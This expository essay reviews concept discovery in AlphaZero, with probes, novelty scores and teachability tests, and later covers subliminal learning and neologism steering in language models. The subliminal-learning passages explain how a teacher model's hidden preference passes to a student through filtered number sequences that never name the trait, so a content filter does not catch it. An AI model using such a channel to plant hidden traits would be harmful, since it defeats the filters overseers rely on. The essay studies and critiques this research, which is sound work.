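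A vector that meets all 68 conditions may therefore describe only this one position. Schut and colleagues expect this, and write that many of the vectors they find represent familiar concepts or apply to a single position. They use two later filters to separate these vectors from the rest: a test of whether a weaker network can learn the concept, and the novelty score.

The method also looks for one concept per plan, though a plan may well have two. Suppose the better line is ahead by (1, 0) at the first step, where it gains space, and by (0, 1) at the second, where it wins back a pawn. With a margin of 1, the only solution of minimal norm is (1, 1), which blends the two concepts, and nothing in the solution indicates that it is a blend. Schut and colleagues hope that the additional inferior lines make such blends less likely, and they leave the relations among several concepts in one plan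 to future work.

Another limit of representing concepts as directions is that a layer may have no direction for a concept, even when it contains the necessary information. In opposite-side castling, one player castles kingside (to the right, from White's view) and the other queenside (to the left). Suppose that both kings have castled and a layer has just two numbers, the first being 1 if White castled kingside and the second being 1 if Black did, and each being 0 otherwise. The concept is present at (1, 0) and (0, 1) and absent at (0, 0) and (1, 1). No vector has a higher dot product with both of the first pair than with both of the second. Its first entry would have to be positive for (1, 0) to score above (0, 0), but negative for (0, 1) to score above (1, 1). A larger network can compute a third number for the combination, and then a direction exists.

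The choice of layer also matters, because a direction that exists in one layer may be missing from another. Schut and colleagues focused on the last layers, where they expected concepts to be more complex and to influence the move more strongly. They chose layer 19, the last before the network splits into its two outputs, and layer 23, on the branch leading to the policy output. In both layers, activations from AlphaZero's games vary along more independent directions than those from human games.

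### Checks on concepts that already have names

Schut and colleagues first tested the method on named concepts, because nobody can mark an unnamed one right or wrong. The 2025 article only summarises these tests, so the figures below come from the 2023 preprint. *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, an undated blog post on the chess site Lichess, gives a short outside account of the data. Each concept had one set of positions where it was present and another where it was absent. The post lists four kinds of concept: the presence of particular pieces, opening systems, quantities calculated by the conventional chess engine Stockfish (such as space and open files), and themes from the Strategic Test Suite, a collection of puzzles that chess programmers use to test an engine's grasp of strategy.

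The researchers solved for a vector on some of the positions and counted how often its constraints held on the rest. In layer 19 the proportions were

| Type of concept | Constraints that held on new positions |
|---|---|
| Pieces | 0.99 |
| Strategic Test Suite | 0.92 |
| Stockfish | 0.76 |

If each constraint compares a position that has the concept with one that lacks it, an unrelated vector should satisfy about half of them. A score of 0.99 is excellent by comparison, but the network receives the location of every piece as input, so the vector only had to recover information the network was given. The other two rows are better evidence of how the method might do with a concept that nobody supplied. The 0.92 is encouraging. The 0.76 is clearly better than chance, but the vector still violates about one constraint in four, possibly because AlphaZero does not measure things like space the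 way Stockfish's programmers did, or because it does not store them along a single direction.

About 10 examples were often enough to find the concept vectors for the pieces. This is surprisingly few for vectors with 16,384 entries, and is probably due in large part to the preference for vectors that are mostly zeros. Needing few examples matters because the search for a new concept has to start from one position and the lines that branch from it. The harder concepts needed more examples, which makes the result less reassuring.

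These figures measure whether a vector can detect a concept, not whether AlphaZero uses it. A number in one layer could track open files without affecting the rest of the network. To test for use, Schut and colleagues amplified concepts. They shifted the activation for a position in the direction of the concept vector, ran the later layers on the altered activation, and looked at the resulting move. Amplifying a vector improved puzzle solving. *Unsupervised methods for concept discovery in AlphaZero*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes other work in which adding or subtracting such vectors controlled the output of the language model GPT-2 and of game-playing agents. Those vectors came from pairs of contrasting inputs, much as the chess vectors come from pairs of lines.

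Amplification is the best evidence of the three, since it changes AlphaZero's behaviour in the expected way. But this evidence comes from named concepts, whose vectors the researchers computed from examples that people had sorted. For a new concept, the search does the sorting, and the comparison is between a good line and a bad one. The good line is always good for AlphaZero's side, so the vector may pick up something as general as "White is doing well", which could satisfy every constraint without teaching a grandmaster anything.

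### From a vector to a set of puzzles

Once they have a vector, Schut and colleagues look for other positions that show the same concept. They run AlphaZero's search on each position in a collection, take its best line and an inferior line, and pass both through the network. The position becomes a prototype if the best line scores at least as high on the vector as the inferior one at every step. In each prototype of a concept, AlphaZero's plan therefore moves the activations the same way relative to a plan it rejected, though the positions need not look alike.

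This test is selective because every step must agree. If an unrelated vector had an even chance at each step and the steps were independent, it would pass a line of 10 steps in about one of every 1,024 positions. But successive positions share most of their pieces, so the steps are not independent, and a vector that is right at step 4 is likely to be right at step 5. Some positions in a large collection will therefore pass by chance. To guard against this, Schut and colleagues train a weaker version of AlphaZero on some of the prototypes and test it on others. Training on prototypes that passed by chance should do little to improve its results on the others, and the researchers drop concepts that fail this test.

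Each prototype becomes a puzzle in which a human player has to choose a move. The solution is the move AlphaZero chose, and the player later sees AlphaZero's continuation as well. The player doesn't see the vector, and the puzzles aren't labeled by concept. Chess coaches also teach with themed puzzles, but their themes usually have names.

The puzzles have the usual weakness of prototypes as teaching material, because all of them are positive cases and none is a near-miss.

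### The queen that turns back

The 2025 paper introduces its prototypes with a position in which White seems about to win by force. White's queen and rooks, the most powerful pieces, are aimed at the right-hand half of the board, the kingside, where Black's weakened king stands on f8. (Letters give the column, from a on White's left to h on White's right, and numbers give the row, counted from White's side.) In Schut and colleagues' own judgement, most players would continue the attack with Rxh5, capturing with a rook on h5. This is plausible, since checkmate is the aim of the game and the attacking pieces are already in place.

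AlphaZero plays Qc1, moving the queen to White's own back row, on the other side of the board from Black's king, to regroup the pieces on the queenside (the left-hand half). Schut and colleagues report that this is the only plan that keeps White's advantage, even though it looks weak. It takes pressure off Black's king, and it is slow, so Black gets time to reorganise and prepare.

The position shows why they compared whole lines. Suppose the inferior line starts with Rxh5. After one move, White has captured something in that line, while in AlphaZero's line the queen has only retreated to c1. By most measures that a player or an older chess program would apply, the position after Rxh5 looks better. The benefit of Qc1 appears only several moves later, when the pieces have reached the queenside. A method that scored single positions by material or attacking chances would have no basis for picking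 out Qc1.

But the constraint has to hold at every step, including the first, so the vector must score the position after Qc1 at least as high as the position after Rxh5, before any regrouping has happened. Unless the concept is a numerical coincidence, the network's activations must already represent the fact that the pieces can be redeployed. This is plausible because the network evaluates a position by what can follow from it, and it fits the finding that directions in the later layers track strategic themes.

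The researchers roughly label this concept as manoeuvres across the whole board. From one example, a player could just as well conclude that the queen belongs on c1 in such structures, that an attack should wait until every piece has joined it, or that capturing on h5 is a mistake here for some tactical reason. More prototypes would rule out some of these readings, but a near-miss position where switching to the queenside was too slow and Rxh5 was right would probably help more.

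### When a puzzle tests calculation

Another concept in the 2025 paper comes with two puzzles. In one, the natural move for White is 9.Be3, which brings a bishop to a central square. AlphaZero instead plays 9.Bg5, Black attacks the bishop with the pawn move 9...h6, and the bishop then retreats to e3. The resulting position is the same as after 9.Be3, except that Black's pawn is on h6 instead of h7.

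This difference decides the game in one variation, where a few moves later White gives up the queen (conventionally worth 9 points) for a knight and a bishop (6 points together). With the pawn on h6, Black's king is exposed and White is better, but with the pawn on h7 White is losing. In the companion puzzle, AlphaZero moves the queen to d2 and, in one line, prepares to offer the pawn in front of its own king to open the position and gain space. Schut and colleagues describe the common idea as using tactics against the opponent's weaknesses for strategic and preventive ends, often by improving where the pieces stand, but they concede that the common element may not be obvious.

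The blog post *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero* questions whether a player who misses 9.Bg5 lacks a concept. Strong players already know that one can provoke a weakening pawn move. They may see the idea and reject it because they overlook a single move deep in the variations, in this case the capture that gives up the queen. AlphaZero would then be better at calculating, and the puzzle would test calculation. Schut and colleagues agree that provoking a weakness is familiar, but say the novelty lies in what AlphaZero combines the idea with and the kind of position where it applies it.

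The objection is a good one, and it applies to the whole step from prototype to puzzle. A vector describes a plan of a dozen steps, but the puzzle is graded on one move. A player can find the move for another reason, or share the plan and miscalculate. A near-miss pair in the blog post can be used to separate understanding the plan from finding the move. The two positions are the same except that the pawn is on h6 in one and h7 in the other. A player who understood what the sacrifice depends on should accept it in one position and refuse it in the other. The player could also be shown the intervening moves, so that the result depended less on calculation.

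### Linking new concepts to named ones

To get some idea of what a vector means, Schut and colleagues place it in a graph with vectors for named concepts from Stockfish and the Strategic Test Suite. Each concept is a point, and arrows with positive or negative weights connect the points. An arrow's weight depends on how strongly the two concepts are related and how often they occur together. The arrow from a new concept to a familiar one can differ from the arrow back.

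In the graph, the concept behind 9.Bg5 has a positive arrow to White's space and a negative arrow from it. The researchers think the positive arrow fits the puzzles, where AlphaZero's plan gains space. They suggest the other arrow is negative because space is easier to gain when White has little of it. The concept also has positive arrows to and from recapturing, which they take to mean that the plan often ends with White winning material back.

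These readings are coherent, but the researchers arrived at them after seeing the weights. If the arrow from space had been positive, one could have said that the plan builds on White's existing space advantage. A fairer test would be to predict from the graph which new positions contain the concept, or to give players the graph and see whether they solve more puzzles. Schut and colleagues offer the graph as a starting point for understanding the concepts.

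Even an accurate graph can describe a new concept only by the known concepts it is linked to. Concepts such as space and recaptures matter in so many chess games that a link to them doesn't give a player a reason to prefer 9.Bg5 to 9.Be3.

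## Tests on networks for novelty and teachability

Schut and colleagues had to discard most of their concept vectors before asking grandmasters to spend hours on puzzles. They also needed some reason to think that AlphaZero has concepts people lack, because otherwise no filter could find any.

### How much of a chess network human concepts explain

A probe is a simple model trained to predict a known concept from one layer's activations. If the probe predicts the concept accurately on new positions, the layer contains that information in a form a simple model can extract.

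McGrath and colleagues trained probes for the parts of Stockfish's evaluation and for 116 other concepts that they programmed themselves. They used up to 100,000 positions from human games for each concept and probed every layer at many stages of AlphaZero's training. Because a good probe score can be misleading, they also trained probes on the raw input, to measure how much of a concept can be read directly from the board, and on an untrained network, to measure how much comes from spreading the input over more numbers. For many concepts, both of these probes did poorly, and scores on AlphaZero stayed low until about 32,000 training steps and then rose quickly. Training must therefore have made these concepts easier to read from the network.

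Scores typically rose through the first ten of the network's 20 main layers and then levelled off. McGrath and colleagues infer that the later layers either choose the move or compute something outside their list of concepts. A few human concepts, including Stockfish's measure of threats, fitted the network less well as it grew stronger. The researchers also split the activations into recurring patterns without using any human concepts, and could not explain most of those in the later layers. An unexplained pattern may be a new concept or an intermediate calculation for choosing the move.

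Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, found a sharper decline in a different network, a transformer (the type of network behind most language models) with 270 million adjustable numbers that plays at grandmaster level without search. They tested three kinds of probe on layers 2, 5, 10 and 15 of 18, using six themes from the Strategic Test Suite, such as knight outposts and control of the centre. In the early layers, the best probes identified well-defined themes with 80 to 85% accuracy. By layer 15, most accuracies were between 50 and 65%, and guessing would give 50% on balanced data.

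Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the deeper layers drift towards "alien representations", which is a stronger claim than their result supports. By layer 15 the network's choice of move is nearly fixed and only information relevant to that move is still needed, so the knight outpost may have been dropped without an alien representation replacing it. Alternatively, the outpost may still be represented in a form that the probes could not learn from about 100 examples each. The most flexible of the three probes, which took a whole layer as input, was the least accurate, which suggests that there was too little data. The main text gives no comparison with the raw input or an untrained network, so some of the 85% accuracy may come from simple board-reading.

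The same paper tests the probes on Chess960, a variant in which the pieces on the back row start in a random order, so that memorised openings are useless. The abstract reports a 10 to 20% loss of accuracy, but the paper's table shows losses of 1.5 to 11.7 percentage points for probes trained on ordinary chess and tested on Chess960, with only four of 18 reaching 10 points. The network also plays Chess960 far worse than ordinary chess, so some loss is to be expected.

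Both studies map the concepts that people and machines share, and find a region where human concepts no longer help much. Neither study can show whether that region contains anything people don't know.

### Counting directions

Schut and colleagues compared AlphaZero's games with grandmasters' games by running 17,184 positions from each set through AlphaZero's network. For each layer, they put the activations into two tables, one for each set of games, with one row per position and one column per activation. They then computed the rank of each table, which is the number of independent directions needed to build all its rows. For example, the rows (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 0) have rank 2 because the third is the sum of the other two.

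| Part of the network | Rank, grandmasters' games | Rank, AlphaZero's games | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 730 | 728 | 7,616 |
| Layer 19 | 7,857 | 8,269 | 16,384 |
| Layer 20 (value) | 64 | 64 | 64 |
| Layer 21 (value) | 86 | 88 | 256 |
| Layer 23 (policy) | 6,544 | 6,771 | 16,384 |

In layer 19, AlphaZero's games span 412 more directions than human games, a difference of about 5%. Schut and colleagues informally treat the number of directions (the rank) as a stand-in for the number of concepts, and take the difference as a first sign that M minus H is not empty.

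The ranks guarantee that AlphaZero's games reach at least 412 directions in layer 19 that the grandmasters' games don't, but they put no useful limit on how many directions only the grandmasters' games reach. The two ranks add up to 16,126, which is less than the layer's 16,384 dimensions, so the two collections could have these ranks without sharing any directions. They must overlap heavily, since both consist of chess, but there could still be many directions that only the human games reach.

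A new direction also need not be a new concept. Suppose a network takes two inputs, one that is 1 when White has castled and one that is 1 when the queens are off the board, and computes a third number that is 1 only when both are true. A collection with one position where only White has castled and one where only the queens are off gives the activations (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), which have rank 2. Adding a position where both are true leaves the rank of the inputs at 2, but its activation is (1, 1, 1), which raises the rank in the later layer to 3. The rank rises only because the second collection contains a combination the first lacks, and any player would understand that combination.

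Schut and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. They argue that if AlphaZero simply reached a wider variety of positions, its games should also have a higher rank at the input, whereas the rank there is slightly lower. But the castling example shows that new combinations can appear without changing the input rank. The input ranks also seem to be near their maximum. Twelve kinds of piece on 64 squares make 768 pairs, and pawns can't stand on 32 of those, which leaves 736. Ranks of 728 and 730 may therefore mean little more than that nearly every piece stands on nearly every square in some game, as it would in almost any large collection of games.

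The main text doesn't report how much the rank varies between two samples of human games, such as games by grandmasters and by club players, or games from the 1950s and the 2010s. If those also differed by 400 directions, the 412 would not be evidence of machine-unique knowledge. The main text also omits the cut-off below which the calculation treats a small number as zero. The comparison is a reasonable guide to which layers to search, and Schut and colleagues also use it that way, but it is weak evidence that AlphaZero has learned something people don't know.

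### The novelty score

The ranks describe whole collections of games. To judge a single concept vector, Schut and colleagues measure how well they can rebuild it from directions typical of each collection.

The directions come from a singular value decomposition, a standard way to write a table Z as a product UΣVᵀ. The columns of V are perpendicular directions in the layer's activations, in order of how much of the table they account for. Write h₁, h₂, … for the directions from human games and a₁, a₂, … for those from AlphaZero's. The novelty score of a concept vector v, using the first k directions of each, is

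novelty(v, k) = min over β of ‖v − Σ βᵢhᵢ‖² − min over γ of ‖v − Σ γᵢaᵢ‖²

where both sums run from i = 1 to k, and β and γ are the weights that give the best fit. The first term is the error that remains after rebuilding v from human directions, and the second is the error with AlphaZero's. A positive score means that AlphaZero's directions do better.

Suppose v is (0.6, 0.8, 0), the leading human direction is (1, 0, 0) and AlphaZero's is (0, 1, 0). The human direction recovers the 0.6 and leaves an error of 0.8² = 0.64. AlphaZero's recovers the 0.8 and leaves an error of 0.6² = 0.36, so the score for k = 1 is the difference, 0.28. If the next human direction is (0, 0, 1) and AlphaZero's next is (1, 0, 0), the errors for k = 2 are 0.64 and 0, and the score rises to 0.64. Schut and colleagues accept a concept only if AlphaZero's directions leave the smaller error at every k they try.

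The published formula uses the wrong matrix. Both the 2025 article and the 2023 preprint take the directions from the columns of U and describe them as a basis for the rows of Z, but with positions as rows, that basis is in V. A column of U has 17,184 entries, one per position, so it can't be subtracted from a concept vector, which has 16,384. Since the calculation could not have run as printed, the mistake is probably only in the write-up, but anyone who repeats the work will need to use V.

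A bigger problem is that the score measures something closer to how rare a concept is in grandmasters' games than to whether grandmasters know it. The directions are ordered by size, so at small k a concept scores well if it is more prominent in AlphaZero's games than in human ones. An idea that grandmasters understand but rarely get to play, perhaps because their opponents avoid it, could pass. Schut and colleagues chose a numerical measure because judging novelty by eye is subjective, and because any description in words will resemble known ideas, since the words themselves are known. They also argue, fairly, that a concept related to familiar ones may still be new in the kinds of position where it applies.

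The test also favors these vectors because the researchers computed them from positions in AlphaZero's games. A random vector would score above zero at any one k about half the time, and would score above zero at every k less often. Of the concepts that reached this filter, 72.9% passed, clearly more than random vectors would. A more demanding test would be to extract vectors from human games by the same method and count how many pass. If most did, the filter would have little value.

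### Teaching a weaker network

Schut and colleagues checked whether a network could learn the concepts before scoring them for novelty. The teachability test is the more important of the two because they define a concept partly by whether it can be taught.

For each concept they find prototypes and divide them at random into a training set and a test set. They then need a student that understands chess but not this concept. They use checkpoints, which are copies of AlphaZero's network saved at earlier points in its training, and measure how often a checkpoint's favourite move matches the finished network's:

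overlap = (number of test prototypes on which both prefer the same move) / (number of test prototypes)

The student is the latest checkpoint with an overlap below 0.2. It trains on the training prototypes, adjusting its move probabilities towards the teacher's by reducing the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. For a single position it is

KL = Σ t(m) × ln(t(m) / s(m)), summed over all moves m

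where t(m) and s(m) are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to the move. Say the teacher gives three moves 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the student gives them 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1. The divergence is 0.7 × ln 3.5 − 0.2 × ln 3.5 ≈ 0.63. If training shifts the student to 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the divergence falls to about 0.03, and both networks now prefer the first move. Finally the researchers measure the overlap again on the test prototypes, which the student has not trained on.

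These probabilities come from the network without the search, but the prototypes are positions where the line the search chooses shows the concept. When the search chooses a different move from the one the network ranks first, the student learns to copy a move that is not the solution to the puzzle.

A stronger teacher could improve a student network with almost any lesson. To control for this, Schut and colleagues trained one copy of the student on positions chosen to illustrate a concept and another on random positions from AlphaZero's games, then tested both copies on both kinds of position.

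| Student trained on | Unseen prototypes of the concept | Random positions |
|---|---|---|
| Prototypes of the concept | Largest improvement | Improves, but less |
| Random positions | Much smaller improvement | Much smaller improvement |

After 50 passes through a small set of prototypes, students performed as well on the concept as AlphaZero did after 10,000 to 250,000 further training iterations of self-play. The students had not seen the test positions before, so they can't have done this by memorizing particular positions.

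The article should discuss the random column more. Students who trained on prototypes improved more even on positions unrelated to the concept, so prototypes seem to be better chess lessons in general. Suppose the prototype-trained student gains 30 points on the concept and 20 on random positions, and the other student gains 10 on each (invented numbers, since the article gives curves). The prototype-trained student's advantage is 20 points on the concept and 10 on random positions, so only 10 points of the advantage are specific to the concept.

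Prototypes may teach the student more than random positions do only because it gets so many of them wrong. By construction, the student initially disagrees with the teacher on more than 80% of the test prototypes, and presumably on a similar share of the training ones, while random positions include many where any decent player finds the move. To separate the effect of the concept from that of difficulty, one could train the student on prototypes of a different concept on which it disagrees with the teacher just as often. If it then did equally well on the original concept, the concept vector would have contributed only a supply of hard positions.

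Using the test prototypes to choose the student adds a smaller bias. Overlap varies a little by chance from checkpoint to checkpoint, and the latest checkpoint below 0.2 is likely to be one where it happened to be low. Some of the later rise could therefore be a return to the usual level.

The students in the published curves are also weak by AlphaZero's standards. They come from 16,000 training iterations. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion, examined games by a version of AlphaZero at that stage for McGrath and colleagues, and found that it had a crude grasp of what the pieces are worth. The version from 32,000 steps beat it in all 100 games. Because such a student still has plenty of ordinary chess to learn, its progress on a set of prototypes can show that the prototypes have something learnable in common, but this might be as basic as counting material correctly.

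The teachability filter removed 97.6% of the candidate concepts, and the novelty score then removed 27.1% of the rest, leaving about 17 of every 1,000 candidates. Schut and colleagues attribute the 97.6% to their rule for choosing the student, but they don't explain how a rule about students eliminates concepts. If the filter mostly removed concepts on which no suitable checkpoint disagreed with the teacher often enough, it tested difficulty more than teachability.

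With so many candidates, some could also pass by luck. Even if only one worthless vector in 100 got through the teachability filter, about 10 of the 24 remaining concepts could be worthless. The filters make it reasonable to show these concepts to people, but they don't establish that each one is real.

### A student that is an earlier version of its teacher

The student in this test is an earlier saved version of the teacher's network, so the two share the same random starting weights and the same training up to that point. Research on language models gives a specific reason to worry about this shared history.

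In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described an effect they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) sets out the procedure. A researcher instructs a language model to love cats and has it continue sequences of numbers, such as "378, 232, 489". A filter removes every reply that contains anything except numbers and punctuation. A fresh copy of the original model then trains on the remaining sequences. When asked for its favourite animal, this copy names cats more often than it did before training, although the sequences never mentioned them.

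A toy network shows how this could happen. It has two weights, a and b, both starting at 0. Its preference for cats is a, and the number it prints is a + b. Training it to prefer cats raises a to 1, so it now prints 1. A student that starts from the same network and trains only to print 1 raises both weights equally, to 0.5 each. Its preference for cats is then 0.5, half of the teacher's, because the two outputs share a weight. If the student were wired differently, so that its preference for cats was a − b, the same training would still raise both weights to 0.5, but the preference would stay at 0. Cloud and colleagues proved a more general version for students that share the teacher's starting point. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) summarise it in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, writing that under suitable conditions, training on the teacher's outputs moves the student in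 a direction aligned with the teacher's own change.

Models can pass on skills this way as well as preferences. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher that had learned to count letters with 97.6% accuracy answered a set of unrelated instructions. A student built on the same model and trained on those answers counted letters more accurately than a control student, which stayed at 26.6%, but far less accurately than the teacher.

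Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, traced much of the effect to a single direction in the activations. They measured the average shift in the teacher's activations caused by the instruction to love an animal, and found that training on the teacher's numbers produced a closely aligned shift in the student. Removing this direction from the teacher's activations while it generated the numbers almost eliminated the effect. The student also acquired random directions that they added to a teacher's activations, which shows that a student sharing the teacher's network can acquire a direction that has no meaning.

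The analogy with chess is imperfect. The prototypes are relevant to the concept, unlike the numbers, and nobody pushed AlphaZero's activations along the concept vector while it chose its moves. But the chess student may likewise improve because every correction from its descendant pulls its weights towards the descendant's, whatever the position is about. The control with random positions partly addresses this possibility, since those corrections come from the same teacher and helped much less. However, a student that is wrong more often gets larger corrections, so hard positions would pull it further. A pull towards the descendant's weights would also explain why training on prototypes helped with random positions.

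Researchers disagree about how robust subliminal learning is. Nief and colleagues found that it depends on LoRA, a method that leaves a model's weights unchanged and trains a small add-on to them. The effect was strongest with an add-on of intermediate size and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the instructions at the top of the conversation. In one case, a student named wolves in 50.4% of its replies when those instructions matched its training, but in only 12.9% without them, against a baseline of 8.9%. Schut and colleagues describe ordinary gradient descent on the student and mention no add-on, so on this evidence the chess test should be fairly safe from subliminal learning. However, Tang and colleagues found the effect when training all the weights of a small language model.

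### Students with a different origin

The obvious control is a student that was not derived from the teacher's network. How much this would help depends on how much passes between separately developed models. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that nothing should pass between them, because a student can trace the teacher's unusual numbers back to the right preference only if the same internal structures produce both.

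Tang and colleagues tested this with small language models from the Pythia family, some of which differ only in their random starting weights or in the order of their training data. They counted a run as a success if the student gave the target animal a higher probability than every control student did.

| What teacher and student have in common | Successful runs | Median rise in successful runs (percentage points) |
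|---|---|---|
| Everything | 97% | 35.3 |
| Starting weights, but not data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Data order, but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 |

Transfer therefore does not strictly require a shared start, though it is far stronger with one. The medians exclude unsuccessful runs, so the typical effect between unrelated models is smaller than the 0.8-point median, although the largest single rise was 61.1 points. Between Pythia and OLMo, which has a different architecture, 14% of runs succeeded, with a median rise of 2.5 points.

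Experiments with larger models gave similar results. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), a Qwen model wrote a million number sequences under an instruction to love cats. After training on these sequences, a Qwen student named cats in 57 to 80% of its answers, and a Llama student did so in a few percent, up from none in 1,000. Each setting had a single run, though smaller repeats showed the same gap. In *Beyond Owls*, a student from the Nemotron family counted letters with 9.5% accuracy after training on text unrelated to the skill, compared with 9.3% for its control. Direct training raised its accuracy to 80.9%, so the student was able to learn the skill.

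These experiments deliberately remove the concept from the lesson. Researchers disagree about whether separately trained networks have the same concepts. In 2024, Huh and colleagues argued for the "Platonic representation hypothesis", which holds that large models converge on similar internal representations even when their training differs. Blank and colleagues, however, attribute the failure of subliminal learning between models to differences in how the models represent concepts.

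They tested their explanation on Qwen and OLMo models with four animals and six emotions. Each model had its own direction for every trait, and they measured whether adding it helped the model predict text the other model wrote under the same instruction. Adding a direction reliably helped a model predict its own text. OLMo's directions made Qwen's number sequences harder for OLMo to predict, which fits the explanation, but they had no effect on how well it predicted Qwen's ordinary prose. Both models surely have the concept of a cat, so the second result is better evidence of the directions' limits than of missing concepts.

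The entries of a concept vector refer to one network's activations and have no fixed meaning in another network. Prototypes can still transfer the concept because they are chess positions, which any chess program can read. A word can likewise transfer a concept between language models. For example, the special meaning that "lack" had for Google's Gemma turned out to hold for Gemini too.

For the chess concepts, a convincing control would therefore give the same prototypes to a student from a separate training run. This is feasible, since McGrath and colleagues trained AlphaZero several times from different random starting weights. If the Pythia results carry over to chess, most of the effect of shared weights would disappear, so any improvement would have to come from the positions and the moves. The student should also improve more on the concept it studied than on an equally difficult one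 it did not study.

The researchers would have to score how good the student's move is, though, rather than whether it matches the teacher's top move. In a popular opening called the Ruy Lopez, Black has two replies that many players consider equally good. Two of McGrath and colleagues' four networks gave one reply a probability of about 90%, and the remaining two gave the other reply 86% and 89%. A student from another run could therefore understand a position and still prefer a different move from the teacher's, which scoring by agreement would count as a failure.

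## New words for concepts in language models

A chess puzzle can convey a concept from AlphaZero to a person because both can read the position. A language model and a person share English, so a researcher can also try to convey a concept between them with a word. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) added new words, or neologisms, to a language model, trained each one to stand for a concept, and asked the model what each word meant. Three of the four researchers had argued earlier that existing words are not enough for understanding AI.

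### Adding a word to a frozen model

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token, it holds a list of numbers called an embedding, and the rest of the network works from these lists. Hewitt and colleagues add a word for single-sentence answers.

1. They freeze the model, so that training cannot change any of its existing numbers.
2. They add a token and copy its embedding from an ordinary word that has nothing to do with the concept. They used "accurate" for the three concepts about length and "single" for the other four.
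3. They take 700 varied questions and have a strong language model answer each one three times in a single sentence. These are the chosen responses. Each comes with a rejected response, which is how the model would normally answer.
4. They add "Give me a … answer" to each question, with the new word in the gap, and adjust the new embedding until the model tends to give the chosen kind of response.

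The main experiments used Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small open model from Google. The model can take the new word as input but cannot generate it. When the word is absent, the model behaves exactly as it did before the word was added.

Step 4 needs a loss, a number that training tries to reduce. Write C for how much the logarithm of the chosen response's probability has risen since training began, and R for the same rise in the rejected response. The intended loss is

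loss = −ln σ(β(C − R)) − ln σ(βC)

Here σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is a positive constant. The first part falls when the chosen response becomes more probable relative to the rejected one, even if both become less probable, as with C = −5 and R = −20. The second part penalises any drop in the chosen response's probability. D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, developed losses with this kind of anchor because a preference between two responses doesn't show whether the better one is good.

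Hewitt and colleagues print a plus sign in their formula where there should be a minus. C − R equals the log-ratio of chosen to rejected under the current model minus the same log-ratio under the original model. The paper they cite for the loss, by D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, has the minus. *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* (Park, Ramamurthi and Terry, 2025), which later reuses the loss, also has the minus.

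Suppose the original log-ratio is −50, because the chosen response is unlike anything the model would normally write. With a minus sign, the quantity inside the first σ (before multiplying by β) starts at 0 and turns positive as soon as the chosen response becomes more likely relative to the rejected one. With the printed plus sign, it starts at −100 and reaches 0 only when the model prefers the chosen response as strongly as it originally preferred the rejected one. Both versions move the embedding in the same direction, but the gradient stays large for much longer with the plus sign. The plus sign is probably an error in the write-up, but anyone reproducing the work should use the minus sign.

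### How well the new words steer the model

Hewitt and colleagues score each word by how much of the gap it closes between the model's normal answers and the training responses. Gemma's normal answers averaged 42.9 sentences, and the single-sentence training responses averaged 1.2, a gap of 41.7. With the new word, Gemma's answers averaged 1.9 sentences, so the word closed 41.0 of the 41.7, or 98%. The other two columns of the table give the same score for the model's own descriptions of the word, used in place of the word.

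| Concept | New word | Long description | Best single synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| Single sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusal | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

The averages include scores above 100%, where a concept overshot. With each concept's score capped at 100%, the new words would average 90% and the long descriptions 78%. The last column is also inflated, because it uses the best of several synonyms, chosen after all of them were scored. The synonym that Gemma gave most often averaged 25%.

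Even so, changing one embedding has a large effect. A simpler loss that only makes the chosen responses more probable averaged 70%. The method also worked on five themes picked at random from AxBench, a benchmark for steering language models. When the theme was references to islands, the model answered a question about promotion at work by describing being surrounded by water with no way to reach the "promotion mainland". For four of the five themes, the answers scored about as well as the training responses.

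Giving the model examples in the prompt is an alternative that requires no training. On five of the concepts, ten examples closed 46% of the gap for Gemma, while trained words closed about 100%. For the much stronger Gemini-2.5-Flash, ten examples closed 96%, so part of the advantage of training an embedding may come from Gemma being small.

A word should also work outside the sentence used to teach it. Words trained only on "Give me a … answer" closed 75% of the gap on average across a handful of phrasings, most of them new, and 52% when a request combined two new words. Hewitt and colleagues raised these figures to 96% and 76% by training for longer on ten phrasings and six negated ones, such as "not" followed by the word.

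### What the model writes about a new word

Gemma can describe the new words to some extent, although nobody trained it to do so. Hewitt and colleagues call these descriptions self-verbalizations. They collected them with a questionnaire of four questions, each in three wordings. In one question they asked what the responses described by a new word are like, and in another they asked for an instruction that would cause such responses. They wrote the opening words of each reply so that Gemma had to continue with a description. Gemini-2.5-Flash then condensed the twelve replies into a single instruction.

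A description might be made up, so the researchers test it with plug-in evaluation. They replace the new word in the prompt with the description and measure whether it changes the answers in the same way as the new word did. The "long description" column of the table gives the results.

Some of the descriptions would help anyone. The one for the single-sentence word specifies a single, complete sentence, and the one for flattery specifies a warm compliment about the user's intelligence. The description of the wrong-answer word is much worse, although it has the highest score in the table. It lists a random word from a small list or a random string of characters, truncated answers, and misspellings, but not incorrectness. The training responses were generated with a prompt for factually wrong or fatally flawed answers, which a random string doesn't much resemble. But the judge, another language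 model, rated only how wrong each answer was, and a random string is a wrong answer. The 127% score therefore shows that the description produces wrong answers, but not that it means the same as the new word.

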